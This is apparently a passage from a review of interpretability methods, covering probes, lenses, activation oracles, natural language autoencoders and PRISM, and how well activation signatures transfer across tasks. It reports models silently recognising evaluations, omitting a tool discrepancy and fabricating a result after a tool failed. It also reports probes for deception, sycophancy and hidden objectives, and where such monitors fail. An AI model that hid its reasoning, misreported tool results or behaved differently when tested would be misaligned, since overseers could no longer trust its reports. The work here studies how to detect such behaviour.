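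It is also unclear whether the active neurons provide any information that output probabilities don't. The number of active neurons rises with the entropy of the model's predictions, so it partly measures uncertainty. Chen and colleagues show that answers with similar entropy can have quite different sets of active neurons, but they didn't test selecting answers by entropy. The method may also favour answers of typical length, because a long answer usually has a larger set than a short one, and if one set is twice as large as another, their Jaccard index can't exceed 0.5.

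### Success before the model answers

In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) try to predict from the question alone whether a model will answer correctly. They record the activation at one of the last tokens of the prompt, before the model writes anything, and train a linear probe on it to predict whether the model will solve the problem. The mathematics problems come from MATH (competition problems), GSM8K (school word problems), AIME and AMC (another American competition), and the programming problems come from LiveCodeBench. The models include several small Qwen models and GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI whose reasoning effort can be set to low, medium or high.

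In most of the tests, the model answers each question five times, and the researchers label the question by whether the most common answer is right. Their main baseline, TF-IDF, predicts success from weighted counts of the words in the question. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the probe's AUROC was 85% on MATH and 78% on GSM8K, compared with 76% and 57% for word counts. The probe's advantage was smaller for programming. Its AUROC was 91% with Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, compared with 86% for word counts, and word counts were slightly better with a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek.

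#### What longer reasoning changes

GPT-OSS-20B solved more problems when it reasoned for longer, but the linear probe's average AUROC fell from 78% to 64%. A nonlinear probe, a small neural network, reached 76% at the high setting. Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest that the information is still there but in a form that a linear probe can't easily read. The results for the three sets of problems behind these averages tell a different story:

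| Problems | Linear, low | Linear, medium | Linear, high | Nonlinear, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 84.8% | 84.2% | 85.5% | 82.3% |
| GSM8K | 76.7% | 66.0% | 68.0% | 61.0% |
| AIME | 73.1% | 60.0% | 37.5% | 85.8% |

The nonlinear probe is better only on AIME, where the test set has 30 problems. At the high setting, GPT-OSS solved 93.3% of them and failed two. The AUROC is therefore an average over 2 × 28 = 56 pairs, and each failed problem appears in half of them. The difference between 64% and 76% is very weak evidence that the signal has become nonlinear.

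There is better evidence that longer reasoning weakens the linear signal, though not on every dataset. On MATH, the probe did as well at the high reasoning setting as at the low one. On AMC, which has 2,975 test problems, its AUROC fell from 79% to 69%. The AUROC of predictions from word counts also fell, from 69% to 63%, so the probe's decline must be partly because the remaining failures are harder to predict from the question. When a model reasons for longer, success probably also depends more on what happens during the reasoning, which a probe can't detect in advance.

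#### Human difficulty and the model's own

Students have also taken the AMC problems, so Lugoloobi and colleagues could compare how difficult a problem is for people with how often a model solves it. They trained separate probes to predict the two measures. The rank correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.83–0.87 for human difficulty, but only 0.40–0.64 for the models' own success rates. For GPT-OSS's success rate, it fell from 0.58 at the low setting to 0.40 at the high one.

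The two probes measure different things. GPT-OSS wrote longer reasoning for problems that students found hard, even when it could solve them reliably. But at all three settings, the probe trained on the model's own results predicted its failures better than human difficulty did.

#### Choosing a model for each question

Predictions of success can save money if they send easy questions to cheap models. Lugoloobi and colleagues train a probe for each of five model configurations and choose the one with the highest value of

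$$\hat p_i - \lambda c_i,$$

where $\hat p_i$ is the predicted probability of success, $c_i$ is the model's average cost on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\lambda$ sets the importance of cost. Suppose a cheap model has a predicted success of 0.80 and a cost of 0.1, and an expensive one has 0.90 and 1. With $\lambda = 0.2$, they score 0.78 and 0.70, so the question goes to the cheap model. With $\lambda = 0$, it goes to the expensive one.

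They report that on MATH this matches the accuracy of GPT-OSS at the high setting at about 70% lower cost. In one configuration, the selected models solved 91.7% of the problems for \$10.35, compared with 92.0% for \$40.00. However, GPT-OSS at the medium setting solved 91.4% for \$11.78 without any probe, so using the probes saves about 12% compared with using that setting for every question.

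## Can activations be read out in words?

A probe can detect only what someone has thought to train it for. This is a problem when a model behaves strangely and nobody knows why. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to messages in English. Researchers could have trained probes only for causes they already suspected. Sparse-autoencoder features avoid this problem, but someone still has to work out what each one means. A readout in words could suggest explanations directly.

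### The logit lens and the Jacobian lens

The logit lens, which Vishnyakov and Gaintseva applied to their directions, can also read an activation $h_\ell$ from an earlier layer. It uses the matrix $W_U$ that normally turns the final activation into token scores:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)),$$

where norm is the rescaling that the model normally does before its output. The result is a ranking of tokens, as if the model had stopped at layer $\ell$. In late layers the words usually make sense, because the remaining layers add little to the residual stream. In early layers, the model may represent the same concept along different directions, and the words are often meaningless.

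Researchers at Anthropic correct for this in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Their Jacobian lens first multiplies the activation by a matrix

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],$$

which measures how a small change at token $t$ shifts the final activation at the same token or a later one, $t'$. The average runs over all such positions in 1,000 prompts. The top words are therefore those that the activation generally makes the model more likely to write, now or later. If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens.

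In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to copy a sentence about a painting while silently working out 3² − 2. When the model was halfway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "arithmetic" in the earlier layers, then "nine" and then "seven". In the last few layers, it showed the rest of "crookedly".

### Which contents a model can report

The Jacobian lens gives every token its own vector. The Anthropic researchers approximate an activation with a small number of these vectors, usually at most 25, and call the approximation the activation's J-space component. This component never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the activations.

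To test whether the J-space part of a concept's vector matters for what a model can report, they asked the model to think of something from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. While the model was running, they swapped its choice for another item, for example soccer for rugby. They swapped either the J-space part of each concept's vector, which carried 6–7% of its variance, or the rest. At equal strength, swapping the J-space part moved the new item into the model's five most probable answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the rest. Using the lens vectors themselves did so in 88%.

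The lens vectors are defined by their effect on the model's words, so changing them unsurprisingly changes the answer. The small effect of the other 93% of the variance is more informative. When the researchers also stopped the new concept from re-entering the J-space in later layers, even the 5% disappeared.

A model can use information that the lens doesn't show. The model continued a passage about past events in the past tense, but "past" wasn't among the lens's top words. It did appear when the researchers asked about the tense before showing the same passage. A missing word is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the information. The standard lens also shows only single tokens, and no single token means "written by the same model".

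### Activation Oracles

A verbaliser is a language model trained to take activations as input and describe them in words. Unlike a lens, it can write whole sentences. Patchscopes, an earlier method, requires no training. It inserts an activation into a prompt and lets the model continue the text. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a model to answer any question about the activations it receives.

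The oracle usually starts as a copy of the target model, the one under investigation. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, the oracle's prompt contains one placeholder token per activation. At the oracle's first layer, the software adds each activation to the residual stream at its placeholder. The prompt also contains the number of the layer the activations came from and a question in plain English.

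Training uses three kinds of question with known answers:

- How will the target model behave? Its system prompt, which the oracle doesn't see, might tell it to act like a pirate.
- Does the text have a certain property, such as a positive sentiment? These questions come from seven existing classification tasks.
- What text came before or after the activation? This needs no labels, so researchers can generate as many examples as they like.

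The best-known test uses the game Taboo. Researchers fine-tune a model to give hints about a secret word, such as "tree", without writing it. They then take the activations at the token that marks the assistant's turn and ask the oracle, "What is the secret word?" The oracle was trained only on the original model's activations, so it can't have learned in training which word is secret.

The oracles were the best method, or tied for best, on three of four such auditing tasks. On the fourth, ordinary prompting could elicit the secret from the model. More training data and more varied tasks both improved the results.

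### Natural language autoencoders

A question can also suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained oracles for *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* and found that rewording a question could shift scores by 10% in either direction. When asked why a model had answered a question about electronic locks as it did, one oracle invented a story about memorable brand names.

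Their natural language autoencoder asks no question. A verbaliser turns one activation $h$ into a text $z$ of up to about 500 tokens, and a second model, the reconstructor, has to recover the activation from that text alone. Training minimizes the average squared error,

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \text{AR}(z) \rVert^2,$$

where $\text{AR}(z)$ is the reconstructed activation. The idea is that a text must contain a lot of information about an activation if another model can rebuild the activation from it.

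The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression and the verbaliser by reinforcement learning, with higher rewards for texts that lead to a smaller reconstruction error. Both begin by training on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text before each activation. Without this initial training, some verbalisers began producing garbled text even as reconstruction improved.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues score reconstruction by the fraction of variance explained:

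$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2}.$$

The denominator is the error from always guessing the average activation $\bar h$. If that error is 0.8 and the reconstructor's is 0.24, the FVE is 0.7. The autoencoders typically reached an FVE of 0.3–0.4 after training on the summaries and 0.6–0.8 after full training.

#### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release. When the model replied in Russian, the descriptions mentioned Russian well before it switched language, and even before the user's message mentioned vodka. They suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language.

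In another case, a tool was rigged to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool, and a separate method that traces the influence of features supported this.

The researchers also looked for signs that the model recognised tests without saying so. They generated descriptions at 50 random tokens of each reply and flagged the transcript if any description referred to an evaluation. This happened in more than 5% of transcripts for 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model's own text never mentioned being tested.

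They chose 5% because the method had flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions (4%). With so few sessions, the true rate could be as high as about 14%, so evaluations just above 5% are not clearly different from ordinary use. Flagging a transcript for any one of 50 descriptions also magnifies small error rates. If each description had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a false alarm, independently of the others, about 4.9% of transcripts would be flagged.

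Changes in the rate are better evidence than the rate itself. The rate fell or stayed the same when the researchers made test prompts more realistic. As expected, it rose when they steered the model towards the idea of being tested and fell when they steered it away. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the measure to compare conditions, not to estimate how strongly the model believes it is in a test.

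### PRISM

An operator may secretly tell a model to recommend one brand of car, alongside a dozen harmless instructions. A general description of the model's activations can easily miss the instruction that matters. *PRISM* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) trains a verbaliser to list all the instructions separately.

PRISM receives layer 16 activations from the last 128 tokens of Qwen3.5-9B's reply. It doesn't receive the prompt or any activations at prompt tokens. A learned projection turns the activations into inputs for a lightly modified copy of Qwen3.5-9B, which writes the list.

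Training starts with about 280,000 ordinary prompts and their lists of instructions. In a second stage, another language model judges several candidate lists for each reply, and PRISM learns from the reward

$$r = \text{coverage} - 0.4 \times \text{hallucination} - \text{length penalty}.$$

Coverage is the share of true instructions that appear on the list, and hallucination is the share of listed instructions that have no support. If a prompt has six instructions and PRISM lists five, of which four match different instructions and one is invented, the reward is 4/6 − 0.4 × 1/5, or about 0.59. The length penalty applies only to lists that are much too long or too short.

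The test set has four kinds of prompts, with 250 of each. Hidden-objective prompts give the assistant a goal and instruct it to conceal that goal. Prompt injections place an unwanted instruction in something the model reads, such as an email. The table shows coverage for PRISM, for an Activation Oracle trained on the same target model, and for GPT-5.5, which was given only the reply. For the last row, Gressel and colleagues kept the reply fixed but stopped its tokens from attending to the prompt when they recorded the activations.

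| Method | Simple tasks | Role and style constraints | Hidden objectives | Prompt injections | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 97.7% | 76.1% | 64.6% | 68.5% | 76.7% |
| Activation Oracle | 89.8% | 39.8% | 41.7% | 42.9% | 53.6% |
| GPT-5.5, reply only | 91.9% | 44.4% | 46.1% | 53.6% | 59.0% |
| PRISM, prompt blocked | 93.0% | 48.1% | 32.8% | 41.2% | 53.8% |

Only 2% of the instructions PRISM listed were unsupported. PRISM found 84% of the covert instructions and 68% of the injected ones, compared with 56% and 54% for GPT-5.5. PRISM's lead in average reward is larger, 0.75 to 0.36, but more than half of that gap comes from the penalty on GPT-5.5's long lists.

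The Activation Oracle did worse on average than GPT-5.5 reading the reply, so access to activations is no advantage if the verbaliser decodes them poorly. PRISM also did worse than GPT-5.5 once its activations no longer carried information directly from the prompt. Most of the information PRISM provides beyond the reply therefore seems to come from the prompt, through attention. This is mainly useful to someone who has the activations but not the prompt, because anyone with the prompt could read the instructions there.

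PRISM also doesn't show which instructions the model is following, because it learned from lists of what each prompt contains. The target model complied with none of 1,500 harmful requests, but PRISM still recovered 61.5% of the harmful instructions.

### The privileged-information objection

PRISM's results raise the more general question of whether verbalisers convey privileged information. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, call information privileged if inspecting a model's internal states reveals it but prompting the model does not. A verbaliser can give correct answers without privileged information. It may recover the input text from the activations and answer from that, or it may use what it learned in its own training. If the text mentions Alice and the verbaliser names her country, the target model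 may have represented the country, or the verbaliser may have recovered only her name and supplied the country from its own training.

Li and colleagues first tested whether common benchmarks, which ask about simple facts such as the currency of the United States, require activations. They compared Patchscopes and LIT (a trained verbaliser of the same kind as the oracles) with an ordinary copy of the model that saw only the input text and the question. For Llama-3.1-8B, LIT and the text-only model both averaged 64%, and Patchscopes averaged 38%. For Ministral-8B, the text-only model did best, averaging 68% compared with 61% for LIT.

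They then trained a model to reconstruct the input text from Llama's activations at layer 15. An ordinary copy of Llama averaged 64% accuracy when answering the questions from the reconstructed text, compared with 61% for LIT on activations from the same layer. The copy matched or beat LIT on four of the six sets of questions and did worse on two. This agrees with the proof by Nikolaou and colleagues that activations determine the input text. A verbaliser can therefore pass such a test by reconstructing the input text.

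#### Facts that only one model knows

To separate the two models' knowledge, Li and colleagues invented people with a country, favourite food and four other attributes. They trained the target model, but not the verbaliser, on biographies of these people. In one version, the attributes fitted the names, so a person with an Italian name might like pizza. In another, they shuffled the attributes. In the third, they made up even the names and attributes. The table shows accuracy for Llama, averaged over the six attributes.

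| Method | Attributes fit names | Shuffled | Made up |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIT | 33% | 4% | 0% |
| Patchscopes | 23% | 12% | 0% |
| Text only | 15% | 1% | 0% |

LIT did reasonably well only when it could guess the answer from the name. When the attributes were shuffled, its answers matched the original, stereotypical attributes better than the ones the target model had learned. Patchscopes probably reached 12% because it gets one attempt per layer and there are few popular sports and board games to guess from.

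Li and colleagues also taught the made-up facts to the verbaliser instead of the target model. LIT then gave the "correct" answer 12–45% of the time, depending on the attribute, although the target model hadn't been taught it. Each attribute had at most ten possible answers, so some of these answers were probably correct by chance.

The zeros in the table don't prove that the verbaliser overlooked information in the activations. When Li and colleagues trained a linear probe on a larger version of the made-up data, the probe was right only 18–38% of the time, again with at most ten possible answers. The target model could answer questions about the people, but it may retrieve such facts after layer 15, the last layer Li and colleagues used. Their main point still holds, because a verbaliser that finds nothing in an activation should not produce a confident answer.

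The objection is weakest for Taboo, where neither the prompt nor the oracle's training contains the secret word. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtract the original model's activations from the Taboo model's and verbalise the difference. If both models read the same prompt, the subtraction cancels much of the information about it, which reduces the input's influence even further. This method revealed the secret word for most of the Taboo models.

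### Reasoning within a single forward pass

Verbalisers would be especially valuable if they could reveal reasoning that a model never writes down. A later test of natural language autoencoders used about 900 school mathematics competition problems. The model had to answer immediately, so it had to do all its reasoning before the first token of the answer. The verbaliser then described the activation at the last token before the answer.

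The table shows the results for Gemma-3-27B on the 123 easiest problems, of which it solved 45.

| The description | Before correct answers | Before wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions the model's answer | 84% | 47% |
| Singles out that answer | 42% | 0% |
| Hints at reasoning that could lead to it | 76% | 14% |
| Resembles a chain of reasoning | 16% | 1% |

Llama-3.3-70B gave similar results. The descriptions contained hints of reasoning but rarely a coherent argument, and they almost never explained a mistake. The verbaliser could have made up even these hints. If it can recover the problem and the answer, it can more easily make up plausible reasoning for a correct answer than for a wrong one.

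As a control, Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented descriptions after seeing only the problems. The reconstructor usually did worse with a single invented description than with the real one, but it did as well with the best of ten. Good reconstruction is therefore not evidence that the reasoning in a description took place.

Another control varied one number in a problem, the price of a can of soup. For all three autoencoders tested, the average activation across the variants gave a smaller error than the reconstruction, so the FVE for these variants was below zero. This is compatible with an FVE of 0.6–0.8 on general text, where activations differ much more and even a rough description improves on the average. But reconstruction can't confirm details as small as a changed number, although Gemma's autoencoder did pick up part of the difference. These models may also do little reasoning of this kind,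 in which case there would be little to find.

### Replies and controls

The developers of both methods accept much of the objection. Anthropic warns that an oracle may draw conclusions that the target model hasn't drawn. For example, the oracle may infer that a user is Irish from several facts that the target noticed but didn't put together. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) acknowledges that reconstructing the text makes oracles hard to evaluate. It proposes improving the conversational training data, including by adding text the target model wrote, and using activations from several layers and tokens.

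Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that a language model with the full input would probably do well on all five of their accuracy tests. They argue that their descriptions can't just copy the input, because the input was usually longer than the 500 or so tokens available. But copying the most relevant sentences might be enough to do well, and the descriptions do sometimes quote the input.

They also checked whether the verbaliser and reconstructor had developed a private code. Paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points or translating them into French reduced the FVE only slightly, so the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

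Many individual claims were nevertheless false. For example, when a text was about Korean history, the description might name a Korean chronicle that the text never mentioned. Claims were more often true when they described general themes rather than specific details, or when they recurred at several tokens. Deleting a true claim harmed reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for verifying individual claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the descriptions to form hypotheses, which they test by other means.

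Researchers can test a hypothesis by editing the description. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to give an odd number, but its system prompt offered a reward for even ones, and it almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, reconstructed activations from both versions and steered the model along the difference. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when they steered it with a random vector, so the reconstructed direction can influence its choice. However, the prompt also stated the reward, so the description need not contain privileged information. The original behaviour was also fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

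#### Identifying an activation without describing it

Several papers object to the training objective. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) points out that a text can contain enough information to identify an activation while describing it wrongly. If a verbaliser always wrote "fishing" for texts about sailing, the reconstructor could learn to turn "fishing" into the right activation, and paraphrasing "fishing" wouldn't expose the error.

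*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites results from a similar system by Chalnev. That system's descriptions picked out the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes classified the same activations better. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) therefore checks separately whether each claim in a description is true of the activation.

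#### Information the model doesn't report

In the strongest reply so far, *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B for the age of a blog's author, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's author. It answered either from the text or from an autoencoder's descriptions of Qwen's activations on that text. It was more accurate with the descriptions for almost all of 32 ways of asking, whereas a text-only baseline had matched the verbalisers of Li and colleagues.

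Qwen may not have formed these judgements while reading. The verbaliser's first training examples came from Claude Sonnet 4.6, and these may have taught it to infer such judgements from whatever the activations contain. The information is also available in the text, since Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone.

Bazzani and Mossing also tried to reduce false claims by rewarding accurate ones. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague. Doing it only for a short phase at the end made the claims more accurate with little loss elsewhere, except that the verbaliser became less sensitive to concepts they had injected by steering.

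Longer training doesn't always improve the descriptions either. All the test scores rose during the first 100 training steps. After that, scores fell for naming plausible methods for mathematics problems and for identifying a book's period, even though reconstruction kept improving. A detail that matters to an auditor may contribute little to reconstruction, so the verbaliser can replace it with one that contributes more.

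Writing hundreds of tokens about every activation also takes too much compute for long transcripts. Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging activations before verbalising them. This made the secret word in Taboo harder to find, because the signal is concentrated at the start of the assistant's turn. But it helped to reveal when Qwen had made up a result after a tool failed, as long as the average covered only the invented passage. Mean pooling has the same advantage and drawback for probes.

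Their hardest test was to identify what caused an answer. The researchers gave Qwen 30 multiple-choice questions with the right option marked, followed by one with a wrong option marked. If Qwen chose the marked option, they removed the mark and asked again to see whether the mark had caused that choice. They then tested whether another model could tell from the descriptions when Qwen had followed the mark. The score improved early on, but neither longer training nor their improvements to the autoencoder raised it further. They also cite an experiment in which autoencoders and several other activation-based methods were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether editing a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Activations may contain little information about what a model would have done with a different prompt.

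## Does a signature hold across prompts and tasks?

A signature usually holds on new prompts like those used to fit it, but it often weakens when the task or format changes. Sometimes the training texts also differed in another way, and the probe learned to detect that difference instead of the intended property.

If all the texts with a property are multiple-choice questions and all the others are chat messages, a probe that responds only to the option letters will classify every text correctly, even held-out texts from the same two sources. Differences in length, topic or prompt wording can have the same effect.

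### A probe that detected the task

In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model has separate internal states for deduction, induction and abduction (inference to the best explanation). They ran Qwen3-14B on 250 problems from each of three benchmarks: LogiQA 2.0 for deduction, ARC-Challenge for induction and αNLI for abduction. They then trained a logistic regression to identify the type of reasoning from the activations at the last token of the prompt. At layer 32 of 40, its accuracy in cross-validation was 100%.

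But each type of reasoning came from a single benchmark, so the examples labeled "deduction" were exactly the examples from LogiQA. The benchmarks also look different. LogiQA gives a passage and four options, ARC asks science questions with four options, and αNLI has only two options.

Sahoo and colleagues then tried to remove the format. They used a regression to predict each activation $h_i$ from the benchmark, the number of options and the length of the model's response, and kept only the remainder:

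$$r_i = h_i - \hat h_i.$$

A probe on these remainders was about 33.5% accurate, compared with 33.3% for guessing. The paper concludes that the separation came entirely from the format.

This subtraction removes too much. The regression uses the benchmark as an input, so $\hat h_i$ is roughly the average activation for that benchmark. Subtracting it gives all three groups the same average, which would remove a real difference in reasoning along with the effect of format. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest removing only the effects of the number of options and the response length, but they haven't tried it.

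Their check on the number of options is also puzzling. A classifier that used only this number was right 33.3% of the time, which is chance, but they take this as evidence that the number partly separates the types. Recognising αNLI by its two options and calling everything else deduction would give 66.7%. The number of options can't fully explain the original probe's accuracy anyway, since the probe was still almost perfect on the two benchmarks with four options.

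The researchers also tested the model's behaviour in two experiments. When they matched its written reasoning to descriptions of the three reasoning types, 42.5% of the matches agreed with the benchmark's label. They call this close to chance, but if they used all 750 problems, chance alone would rarely give more than 37%. They also steered the model from one type of reasoning towards another on problems it had got wrong. It then solved 40.0% of them, compared with 31.7% when steered in random directions. The test used at most 15 problems, so the difference is about one problem.

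The experiment shows that a probe's perfect accuracy is no evidence of separate reasoning modes when each mode has its own benchmark. Qwen3-14B may still reason differently across the three tasks.

### Splits, shuffled labels and control tasks

The least demanding check is to make sure no prompt appears in both the training set and the test set, as Ardoin and colleagues did for their steered texts. Laubrock went further and held out whole groups of texts that shared a source. Sahoo and colleagues couldn't have done this with their data, because holding out a benchmark would have left no training examples of its class.

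To check whether the procedure itself inflates the score, researchers shuffle the labels at random and retrain the probe. Its accuracy should then be close to chance. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a probe was 63.6% accurate at identifying which of ten emotions a description expressed. With shuffled labels, its accuracy was 10.6%, close to the 10% expected from guessing.

However, shuffling the labels breaks their link to everything in the texts, including accidental features. Sahoo and colleagues' probe passed a test against 5,000 random relabellings (p < 0.0002), even though it may have detected only the benchmark.

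A more informative control shuffles the labels but preserves the suspected confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to sort activations from a chain of thought into successes and failures. Success is more common at some positions in the text than at others, so a probe could score well by detecting the position. The control therefore shuffles labels only among activations at the same position. A probe that detects only the position should do equally well on the real and the shuffled labels. The probes did better on the real labels in all 50 cases, and their AUROC was higher by an average of 28 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 26 points for Qwen2.5-7B. Laubrock similarly shuffled labels within each source group.

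This method builds on the control tasks that Hewitt and Liang introduced in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They wanted to know whether a probe finds grammar in a model's activations or just memorises which words are nouns. In the control task, every word gets a random part of speech and keeps it wherever it appears, so a probe can succeed only by memorising. They define selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. The table shows their results for ELMo, an older language model.

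| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The network is no better at grammar in practice but much better at memorising, so its high accuracy tells us less about ELMo.

Selectivity also depends on how easily the activations reveal each word, not just on the probe. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), accuracy on the control task fell substantially when the activations came from a random model. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is unlike real language, because it always gives a word like "love" the same label, even though "love" can be a noun or a verb.

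### Classifiers that see only the text

A text-only baseline tests whether simple features of the text would have been enough. Laubrock uses four kinds: short sequences of characters, short sequences of words, 14 surface statistics such as length and punctuation, and the average of the tokens' vectors before any layer has processed them.

In the emotion experiment, weighted word counts reached 54.6% and the best probe reached 63.6%, so the words alone accounted for about five sixths of the probe's advantage over guessing.

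How much activations add to word counts depends on the property being detected. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports that word counts detected jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safety training) with an AUROC of 98.1%. The best activation probe reached 93.2%, but the probes were at a disadvantage because they had been transferred from another model without new labels. For sentiment, the activation probes scored at least 13 points higher than word counts, probably because negation and sarcasm matter more there.

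Probes for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong, can do only slightly better than classifiers based on word counts. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), they did better by only 1–3 points on Gemma-3-12B and 3–8 points on Llama-3.1-8B. The gap shows only that word counts miss something, which a better text classifier might find. The paper concludes that Llama's activations contain some information that the text doesn't, but this can't be literally true, because the text and the weights together determine the activations.

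A probe's advantage over a text-only classifier can be an artifact of the dataset. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes probes for unsafe requests that beat a text-only classifier by 15–20 points on one benchmark, but by only 3–20 points on an independent set of prompts. The probes also flagged 29–42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. It is therefore best to compare probes with the text-only baseline on new data as well. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports this comparison for probes that detect high-stakes conversations. On the new datasets, a baseline based on word statistics did much worse than the best probe.

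### Separating format from the property

If researchers suspect that a probe relies on an accidental feature of its training data, they can build data in which that feature no longer predicts the label. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, did this for probes meant to detect whether a model recognises a test. Such probes usually learn to separate benchmark questions from real user messages, so they could be detecting only the benchmark format.

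Devbunova combined both contexts with both formats. She took benchmark questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, and user messages from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. She had a language model rewrite some of the user messages as benchmark questions, and used opening lines from a dialogue benchmark as informal test prompts. She also matched the benchmark questions and the ordinary user messages by length, because the questions had a median of 248 characters and the messages 113.

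The table shows how often a probe on Llama-3.1-8B classified each kind of prompt as a test. Ideally, the first two columns would be 100% and the last two 0%.

| Training data | Benchmark questions | Informal test prompts | User messages | Rewritten user messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions and user messages | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four kinds | 98.5% | 100% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

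The first probe detected the benchmark format, not formal language. When Devbunova gave user messages an academic tone but no benchmark format, the probe classified almost none of them as tests.

Training on all four kinds fixed the errors in the table. Devbunova concludes that the second probe learned the context, and *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) also describes this as recovering a genuine signal. But both kinds of user message come from ShareGPT and none of the test prompts do, so the second probe could be recognising ShareGPT's content, even when rewritten. It also classified none of 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench as tests, although both are benchmarks. Devbunova concludes from this that such probes aren't general safety monitors. We would also expect this result if the probe hadn't learned what tests have in common.

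### New topics for the authorship classifier

Ardoin and colleagues tested whether their authorship classifier depends on the news topic. They trained it on human and Llama-3.1-8B summaries from one of five BBC sections (world news, UK news, technology, business and entertainment) and tested it on the other four. The lowest of the 20 AUROCs was 99.49%, for a classifier trained on technology and tested on entertainment. Technology was the smallest section, so having fewer training texts may partly explain the lower score.

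The signature clearly doesn't depend on the topic, but this is a mild test because the outlet, the task and the instructions to the model stayed the same. A classifier that had only learned to tell the BBC's house style from the style these instructions produce would have done just as well on every topic. The result for all topics combined is also identical to the earlier result with the article in the prompt, so the classifier apparently had the article's context throughout.

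A stricter test would train on the BBC summaries and evaluate on summaries from another news outlet, with a different instruction to the model. It would still cover only summarization. SV-Detect did worse when it moved from creative writing to news, and classifiers for planted signatures also lose accuracy on new datasets.

### Deception, high stakes and sycophancy on unfamiliar data

Safety monitors have to work on unanticipated conversations, but they often fail to. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) cites probes for malicious inputs that were over 98% accurate on familiar data but had learned to detect trigger words. It also cites an experiment in which the AUROC of such classifiers was 8–16 points lower when researchers held out a whole dataset from training.

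*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) compared five probes for each of three behaviours in Llama-3.1-8B. Two probes used a mean difference, with either the last token or an average over tokens. The other three used logistic regression, with the last token, an average over tokens, or a learned weighting of tokens.

For deception, the model received the same unfinished fact after a system prompt that described it as either honest or deceptive. The probe used only activations at the fact, where the wording was identical, so a text-only classifier couldn't have told the two cases apart from those words. The high-stakes examples were 3,000 synthetic user messages. In the sycophancy examples, a professor stated a belief and the assistant replied. The assistant agreed with a professor who was right in 29% of the non-sycophantic examples,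 so agreement alone wasn't a reliable cue for sycophancy.

The table shows the highest AUROC among the five probes on held-out texts like the training texts and on new data.

| Behaviour | New data | Familiar data | New data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | AI Liar: same answer, different situation | 100% | 99.2% |
| Deception | Roleplaying: honest or deceptive answer | 100% | 70.6% |
| High stakes | Real conversations with several turns | 99.6% | 77.4% |
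| Sycophancy | The same exchange about arithmetic | 97.6% | 87.9% |

Bajwa and Poesio conclude that probes transfer better to data that resemble the training data. AI Liar resembles the training data in that only the context makes an answer deceptive, whereas in Roleplaying the answers themselves differ. The arithmetic examples follow the same template as the other sycophancy examples, but the real conversations differ greatly from single synthetic messages.

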